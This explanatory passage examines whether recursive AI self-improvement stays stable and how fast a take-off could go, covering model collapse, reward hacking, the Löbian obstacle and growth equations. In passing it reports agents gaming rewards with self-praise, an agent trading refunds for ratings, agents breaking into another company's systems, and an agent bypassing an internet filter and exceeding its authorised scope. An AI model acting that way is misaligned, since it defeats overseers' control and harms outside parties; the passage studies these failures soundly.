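The perfect handover is the least realistic part of this example. A fresh copy has only its predecessor's notes to work from, so if they contain the mistaken premise, as they would have in the vending-machine run, the new copy starts with it too. Leaving out most of the notes reduces that risk but discards what the AI has learned about the project, and this accumulated learning makes a long line of thought more valuable than many short ones.

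## Checking whether each new generation stays stable

Restarting from a saved copy repairs a run that has gone wrong, because developers already know that the copy works. A new generation of AI has no such record. In recursive self-improvement, each new system must keep what worked in its predecessor and improve on it. Later generations can inherit any fault that nobody notices. If each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a serious hidden fault, a line of ten generations has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, even if every system stays steady within a single run.

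### Losing information from one generation to the next

Language models trained on text written by earlier models also learn those models' mistakes and omissions. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the resulting decline, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Its main cause is sampling, which *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times, see no 2s, and make a new die whose odds match those rolls. The new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die modelled on it. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 73% chance of missing at least one face.

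Rare knowledge can disappear in the same way. If a fact appears in a share $q$ of a model's outputs and the next model learns from $M$ samples of them, the chance that none of the samples contains the fact is $(1-q)^M$. A fact that should appear once on average has a 37% chance of being lost, while one that should appear five times has less than a 1% chance.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that in simple cases variety eventually disappears if each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the previous one. This can take a long time. If each model exactly copies the frequencies in its $M$ samples, the chance that two random outputs differ falls on average by a fraction $1/M$ each generation, so with 1,000 samples it takes about 700 generations to halve. Real models lose information faster because they also fit their data imperfectly.

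To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small Meta model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage in the training text, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each token, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations when they kept none of the original text. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, the models got only slightly worse.

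Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that keeping all the original data works better still. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to everything collected so far. In image generators, errors still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when it was replaced.

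They also worked out the math for a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, later errors grow roughly as follows.

| Data for each new model | Error after $n$ generations | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last model's output | $n$ | 10 | 100 |
| The last model's output, in growing amounts | $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ | 2.9 | 5.2 |
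| All data so far, including the original | at most $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. By the tenth generation, the newest output is a tenth of the data, so its random errors add only a hundredth as much as they would if it were all of the data.

*Context Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked instead whether errors grow without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. They note that perplexity in the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse on some definitions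 but not on others. A halt in gains would matter for a take-off even if no model got worse.

Larger experiments suggest that synthetic data can help if it starts from human writing. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion weights. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Used alone, textbooks that an AI wrote from scratch did notably worse than web pages. This fits the sampling explanation, because a rephrased page can contain facts that the AI would never have produced unprompted. But Kang and colleagues studied only one generation, so their results don't show whether the gain would last for ten.

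### Choosing what the next model learns from

Developers can also filter a model's output before training on it. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and a filter accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the faulty ones. Then 75% of the accepted programs are correct, so the next model learns from better examples than its predecessor produced on average. If the filter starts accepting both kinds equally often, only 50% of the accepted programs are correct, the same as without filtering.

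*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested such filters on four small programming models. In each of five rounds, every model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. Some filters used fixed outside rules, while others used the model's own judgement. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that solved the problems in one standard test, with the best filter of each kind.

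| Model | At the start | No filter | Outside rule | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse, and Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs outside checks, partly because one kind of self-review gave higher scores as the programs got worse. Their results support this conclusion only weakly. Self-review produced the best final score for three of the four models in the table, and on a second test two models did best with no filter.

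The outside rules were also very lax. They checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive, but never whether it gave the right answer, so a program that compiled but added two numbers incorrectly would pass. AI companies can test whether answers are correct, so the experiment is better evidence against weak filters than against self-training in general.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves, again for a simple statistical model, that filtering synthetic data with an outside checker can prevent collapse, but that the model gradually converges on the checker's estimate, whether or not it is right. For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, the checker's estimate is 1, and the model's estimate starts at −3. If each round halves the gap between the two estimates, the model's estimate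 goes from −3 to −1, 0, 0.5, 0.75 and so on towards 1, so its error falls for two rounds and then rises.

A similar pattern appeared in a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. A checker trained on 60,000 images selected the best of its output for 40 rounds. The generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

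This suggests that self-improvement can continue as long as the checks provide knowledge the model lacks. Running a program or verifying a proof can expose errors nobody had noticed, so programming and mathematics may have plenty of room for progress. But a person or another model usually judges the choice of research direction, and the successor would inherit that judge's biases.

### Drift in agents that change themselves

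A successor can keep its abilities but become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by retraining, by storing lessons from past work, or by rewriting their tools and procedures. One programming agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, spent three rounds summarising strategies from ordinary software tasks. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its memory and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

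Retraining caused a more gradual decline. In models that set and solved their own programming problems, safety scores fell steadily over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues found that such a decline can occur without any explicitly harmful training data. A simulated customer-service agent changed suddenly. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

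Repairs helped only partly. Telling the programming agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before retraining. Deleting the programming agent's memory should undo the change, but would also erase whatever it had learned. These were quick fixes, and a company with more time might do better.

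Slow drift is easy to miss if developers compare each system only with the one before. Suppose they reject any version that differs from its predecessor by more than 5 percentage points on some measure of behaviour. Twenty changes of 2 points would all pass, but if they all went in the same direction, the last version would be 40 points from the first. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving systems, therefore measures drift from the original model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends keeping versions separate, testing each on unseen tasks, checking that old abilities still work, and being ready to return to an earlier version.

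### When the reward stops measuring the goal

Many AI systems now improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Someone has to define the reward, and long training can expose differences between that reward and the real goal.

One way to train a model without an answer key is to have it answer each question many times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model towards giving its most common answer every time. If the model starts out answering a question correctly 40% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, it ends up always wrong on that question. When the right answer is already the most common, the same training makes the model more reliable.

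*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found both effects in practice. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training with true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly all the settings tested eventually failed, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. A short trial could therefore make this method look like a safe way for an AI to train itself.

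*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that learned to search for information. By step 1,000 its reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of answers that exactly matched the correct ones had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected that the limit on answer length was cutting responses short, so they doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. They concluded that the problem was the design of the reward, not the length limit.

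Developers can often recover from such failures. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose training sometimes narrowed to a few repeated behaviours before it had learned all it could. If variety falls and stays low while the reward has stopped rising, the system returns to the last copy from before the collapse and resumes training with smaller updates and a stronger incentive to explore. This works only if the reward still reflects the real goal.

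When another model sets the reward, the AI being trained may learn to raise its reward with praise. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to insert praise for its own answers, which raised its score without making the answers more accurate. The developers countered this by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

### Trusting a more powerful successor

Testing can reveal these faults after they appear, but a cautious AI might require proof in advance that its successor is sound. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is useful. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, examines a difficulty for any agent that requires such proofs.

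The agent can't check every decision its successor will make, because a more capable successor will think of things that it can't. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal rules, the agent must show, for every statement $\varphi$, that

$$\text{if the rules prove } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}.$$

By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system of this kind can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only if it can already prove $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "this plan is safe", the agent can show that its successor's proof of safety would be trustworthy only if its own rules already prove that the plan is safe. It therefore can't give blanket approval to reasoning it hasn't done. Adding that sentence to the rules for every $\varphi$ doesn't help, because the enlarged rules would need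 the same guarantee for their own proofs.

The agent could instead build a successor that uses weaker rules, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But then the rules get weaker with every generation. An agent that started with ten layers of extra assumptions and gave up one each time would have none left after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but thought these methods only partly solved the underlying problem.

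Later work relaxed the demand for certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. In the long run, it learns to trust its own later probabilities, roughly as a person might expect to be better informed next year. The method is far too slow to use in practice. Also, even if a system can trust its successor's beliefs, the successor may not keep the same aims.

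The obstacle would probably not slow an AI that relies on testing. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that where proofs are unavailable, working self-improvement systems run each change and use the results. Human developers also build new models without proving them sound. But ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. These estimates are reliable only if the tests resemble real use and the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

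### How instability takes up calendar time

In 2026, leading developers lost weeks to problems of this kind. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

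The next delays had no set end date. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal.

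None of these cases involved model collapse. The systems were capable, but did things their developers had not allowed. The delays also reflect weak security around the models, so they don't measure how long it takes to repair a model's behaviour. Each developer chose to delay, and one that was more worried about its rivals might have carried on and passed the fault to the next generation.

A fixed delay matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. A two-week delay would add 4% to the 12-month research cycle in the earlier example, but 18% to the version shortened to two and a half months.

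Repair may speed up too. In August 2026, researchers reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. If this holds for new faults, AI could do much of the repair work at its own speed. But these were known failures, and mitigating a failure doesn't always remove it. Suppose a fault takes two days to notice, ten days to repair and two days to test. If the repair becomes 50 times faster, the total delay falls from 14 days to just over four, nearly all of it for noticing and testing. An AI could speed up those stages as well, but if it tends to miss the same problems as the faulty system, it could approve repairs that haven't worked.

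## Turning the limits into a take-off estimate

A two-week delay or a three-month training run lengthens one round of self-improvement. Its effect on the whole take-off depends on how many rounds there are, how much each one adds, and whether later rounds get shorter. Many forecasters describe the whole process with a single equation instead of modeling separate rounds.

### The standard growth model

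Let $A$ be a measure of an AI system's ability. The usual model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r,$$

where $k$ sets the initial pace and $r$ describes how strongly ability speeds up further improvement. If $r$ is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is above 1, doublings get shorter and growth is singular. If $r$ is below 1, ability may keep growing forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

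More precisely, each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the totals are as follows.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to pass every finite level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 37 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
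| 1.5 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 year | 1 year |

A forecaster who can't tell 0.8 from 1.2 therefore can't tell a decade from three years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists arrive at a value for $r$. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances. If $L$ is the number of researchers, this gives

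$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $\lambda$ is at most 1 and $\beta$ is above zero. With a fixed human staff, $r$ is $1-\beta$, so progress slows. Now let AIs do all the research, and let $A$ measure how efficiently they use computing power. The same chips can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to $A$, and $r$ becomes $1+\lambda-\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, $r$ rises from 0.5 to 1.1. Automation can therefore turn slowing growth into singular growth even though ideas are as hard to find as before.

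In this model, the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence does not. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on increasing their own intelligence.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. Suppose each researcher benefits slightly from the others' work, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The rate of improvement is then proportional to $A \log A$, and $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is finite on every date. In general, if $dA/dt = f(A)$ and $f$ stays positive, the time needed to pass every finite level is

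$$\int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)},$$

and growth is singular only if this is finite.

### Improvement in rounds

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately starts to help with the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a better AI before it can work on its successor. Ord compares this delay with the one in the feedback howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is too short to matter much. For AI, a step could last months or years.

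If each round adds $f(A)$ to ability, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n).$$

If $f(A) = A^2$ and ability starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds. It remains finite after any number of rounds. In the corresponding differential equation, ability becomes infinite after one unit of time, when the version with one round per unit has only reached 2.

To put dates on the rounds, we need the generation time $T_n$, which is how long round $n$ takes. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both of these hold:

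$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad A_n \text{ grows past every finite level}.$$

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. They shrink towards zero, but too slowly to fit into a finite time. The first million take about 14 years, and the total eventually passes any number of years. Growth is then not singular, however large the factor by which ability rises in each round.

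If round $n$ instead lasts $1/n^{1.01}$ years, the total time is finite, and growth is singular even if round $n$ adds only $1/n$ to ability. But the total is about 101 years, so singular growth isn't necessarily fast.

The argument in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one, then six months meets both conditions. Any minimum generation time violates the first condition. If each generation takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount.

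Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, take decades. Better methods for a model's main training run take months. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes the model a good researcher. Such quick gains would probably run out unless the slower parts improved too.

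### From human pace to a plateau

Ord sketches a path with four phases. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AIs take over the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate itself rises. When rounds can't get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, provided each round still multiplies ability by about the same factor. Finally, ability levels off near a ceiling.

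The ceiling needn't be the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Growth might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or earlier, because the training data lack some kinds of knowledge or the first system had a weakness that its successors never overcame. A standard equation for levelling off is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right),$$

where $A^*$ is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of what it would be with no ceiling at all, so there is little warning.

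A minimum generation time gives little warning either. Suppose each generation doubles ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. If this continued forever, ability would become infinite after ten years. Suppose instead that no generation can take less than a month. This limit doesn't affect the first 24 generations, which take a little over nine years. A forecaster who fitted a curve to them would predict infinite ability within ten months. Ability would actually grow about 500-fold in that time, so the forecaster would still be right to expect very fast growth.

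For this reason, Ord warns that a short run of data can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. For example, if growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after continued in the same pattern, ability would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. This is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Slow growth today can also speed up later. A measured $r$ above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, but Ord would also look at how $r$ is changing and how far generation times could fall. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times.

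### A worked forecast

Suppose a take-off consists of ten rounds, each of which doubles ability, and the first round takes six months. Ability then grows by a factor of 1,024 over the ten rounds.

| Later rounds | Total time |
|---|---|
| Each takes as long as the first | 60 months |
| Each takes half as long as the last | 12 months |
| The same, but no round takes less than a month | 17.5 months |
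| Each takes half as long as the last, plus 2 months of stability testing in all ten rounds | 32 months |

With the one-month minimum, the first three rounds take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the other seven take a month each. Testing adds 20 months to the 12 that the rounds would take without the minimum.

The minimum rules out singular growth. After the first ten doublings, every further ten take another ten months. Without the minimum, all the doublings after the first ten would have to fit into nine hours, including the design and training of each new AI. A thousandfold gain in 17.5 months is still very fast. Bostrom would call it a moderate take-off, but most companies and governments would struggle to keep up.

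The next table changes one input at a time and gives the months needed for a gain of at least 1,024 times.

| Change | Halving only | With 1-month minimum | With 2 months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 17.5 | 32 |
| First round takes 12 months | 24 | 28.5 | 44 |
| Rounds shorten by a quarter each time, not a half | 22.6 | 23.8 | 42.6 |
| Each round quadruples ability | 11.6 | 12.5 | 21.6 |
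| Each round adds only 50% | 12 | 25.5 | 48 |

The estimate depends most on whether rounds get shorter, which can cut the total from 60 months to 12. If they do, most of the remaining time is the part of each round that can't shrink, multiplied by the number of rounds. The gain per round therefore hardly matters if rounds can keep halving without limit, but if each round includes testing that can't be shortened, changing the gain moves the total from under two years to four.

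In this calculation, faster thinking shortens the early rounds, while training runs and experiments set the minimum length of a round. The earlier example of a 12-month research cycle could be shortened to 2.5 months, and with that minimum the ten rounds take 29 months. Instability adds testing and may force developers to repeat rounds. If one attempt in five fails its tests, each round takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the 32 months become 40.

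The halving case also depends on very rapid software progress. Suppose training takes most of each round and ability is proportional to effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. To double ability and halve the training time on the same chips, researchers must make the algorithms four times as efficient in every round. Over ten rounds that is a millionfold improvement, which would take more than 12 years at the past rate of about threefold a year.

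### How forecasters treat the limits

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of take-off in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson thought progress comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so no project would leave the rest behind. But his *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) compares the farming and industrial revolutions and suggests that another change on that scale could make the world economy double in a week to a month, instead of about 15 years.

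At one doubling a month, a thousandfold gain takes ten months, so Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree more about who would benefit from a take-off than about whether it could be fast. Yudkowsky's version requires generation times of hours or days, which would be impossible if long training runs were needed. Hanson extrapolates his growth rate from two past events, which leaves unexplained how factories could be built that quickly.

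Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives no minimum time for a take-off. He concludes that the speed depends on how quickly better algorithms and hardware arrive, and that a take-off could be very fast if a roughly human-level AI could improve just by running larger simulations, without new ideas. One reason to think that extra intelligence would keep bringing gains is a 50-year study of gifted young people. Among those selected as one in 10,000, 19% had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the top quarter of the most able 1%, 3.8% of the bottom quarter of that 1%, and 1% of the general population.

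Returns to ability seem to continue to the top of the human range, though talented people also get better education and more opportunities. Sotala argues that an AI could learn a great deal from existing records without waiting for new experience, as AlphaGo learned Go from human games and from playing against itself. He makes a good case that we can't rule out a rapid take-off, but not knowing the minimum time doesn't show that it is short. He also wrote in 2017, before training runs of several months became an obvious candidate for the minimum.

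Eth and Davidson address that obstacle in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), the Forethought analysis that found software improving faster than the research effort behind it. They accept that training an AI from scratch takes months and that experiments need a lot of computing power, but they find possible ways around both. One is for AIs to speed up training itself, so that each generation takes less time than the last. As Ord points out, they don't claim that this could continue forever. Their conclusion therefore requires only that generation times shorten enough for a burst of rapid progress before they reach their minimum.

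In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the size of that burst, putting a 60% chance on at least three years of AI progress in under a year and a 20% chance on more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year. With threefold yearly gains in software, the combined rate is about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the millionfold gain in the halving example would take a little over five years. By Davidson and Houlden's estimates, a gain that large in under a year is therefore plausible but not the most likely outcome.

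The result depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of them said these limits were guesses from interviews and agreed that the model should have used a much wider range, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long each stage would take human researchers and divides that by the speed-up from AI. The speed-up is fivefold when AIs can do all the coding and 2,000-fold by the time they are superintelligent, so more than a century of human research fits into about a year. At the final speed, a year of human progress takes less than four and a half hours, so a minimum generation time would matter most in the last stages. If there is such a minimum, the forecast can be right only if most of the late progress comes from updating AIs that are already running, rather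 than training new ones from scratch. In December 2025 the same forecasters published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### Is progress already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, where it speeds up even if staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their data, making effective computing power ten times greater adds about 15 points. Their condition is

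$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1,$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, and $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first term is 1. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

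They compare this threshold with progress since Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time. Even if researchers' productivity had quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, it would have risen only about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

The margin is less secure than it looks, because both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. This would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If instead research effort has started to grow tenfold a year, now that companies devote so much more computing power to AI coding, the threshold in the original calculation rises to 32%. They also acknowledge that the fourfold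 productivity gain is probably too high. They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

They also describe how acceleration could stop if computing power stayed fixed. Suppose ability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power for training. With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. This is an extreme version of evidence that the most valuable algorithms work best in very large models. Researchers may have found such algorithms only because chips were becoming plentiful, however, and might look for a different kind if they weren't.

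Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AIs could keep getting better at making training more efficient, where results are easy to check, without improving as quickly at most other work. A slower loop might also sustain progress over longer periods, as more capable AIs earn money that pays for more chips and data.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic's own figures show that AI's share of research work has grown much faster than research has sped up. The share of the work that Claude "led" had risen to 26% by August 2026, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

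These findings are compatible. To double the pace of research, even infinitely fast AIs would have to take over work that fills half of the research cycle. AIs that worked ten times faster than people would have to take over 56%. Most of the speed-up also comes only once AIs do nearly all the work. If the AIs are infinitely fast, raising their share of the cycle from 26% to 52% increases the speed-up from 1.35x to 2.1x, while raising it from 90% to 95% increases it from 10x to 20x. The fact that the pace hasn't doubled so far is therefore weak evidence about what happens when little human work remains.

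The quality of AI's research decisions may be a better early sign of a take-off than its share of the work, because good decisions reduce the number of experiments needed and faster coding doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But Anthropic was judging its own model, and choosing a better next step is easier than running a whole research programme.

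Forecasters didn't expect a large acceleration soon. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Both groups answered before AI's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can change a forecast by years, even if its inputs are right.

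- Treating doubling time as generation time. If a round takes $T_n$ and raises ability from $A_{n-1}$ to $A_n$, the doubling time is $T_n / \log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})$. Suppose every round takes six months, but ability rises 2-fold, then 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, as it would in the halving argument. But the generation time hasn't changed, so growth can't be singular.
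- Counting a speed limit twice. If thinking fills 60% of a research cycle and becomes 50 times faster, the cycle becomes 2.4 times faster. A forecaster who measures that 2.4 has already allowed for the waiting. Treating it as the speed of thought and applying Amdahl's law again gives 1.5. In the same way, the 2.5-month cycle already includes 18 days of human review, so a forecaster who adds testing to it should add only the extra time.
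- Assuming that growth must be slow if it isn't singular. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.
- Mixing up two measures of returns. The $r$ in the growth equation is $1+\lambda-\beta$ when AIs do all the research, but forecasters often report $\lambda/\beta$, which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. Both are above 1 in the same circumstances, but they aren't equal. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$ they are 1.1 and 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, using the wrong one cuts the time for ten doublings from 3.7 years to 2.9.
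- Taking an infinite score for infinite ability. An AI that succeeds at 99% of tasks fails once in 100, and one that succeeds at 99.9% fails once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task. Ord gives the same warning about METR's time horizons.
- Comparing take-offs that start at different points. AI 2027's year begins when AIs can do all the coding, while Davidson and Houlden start when AIs can do all AI research. If it takes two years to get from one point to the other, two forecasts that both predict "a year" disagree by two years about when it ends.
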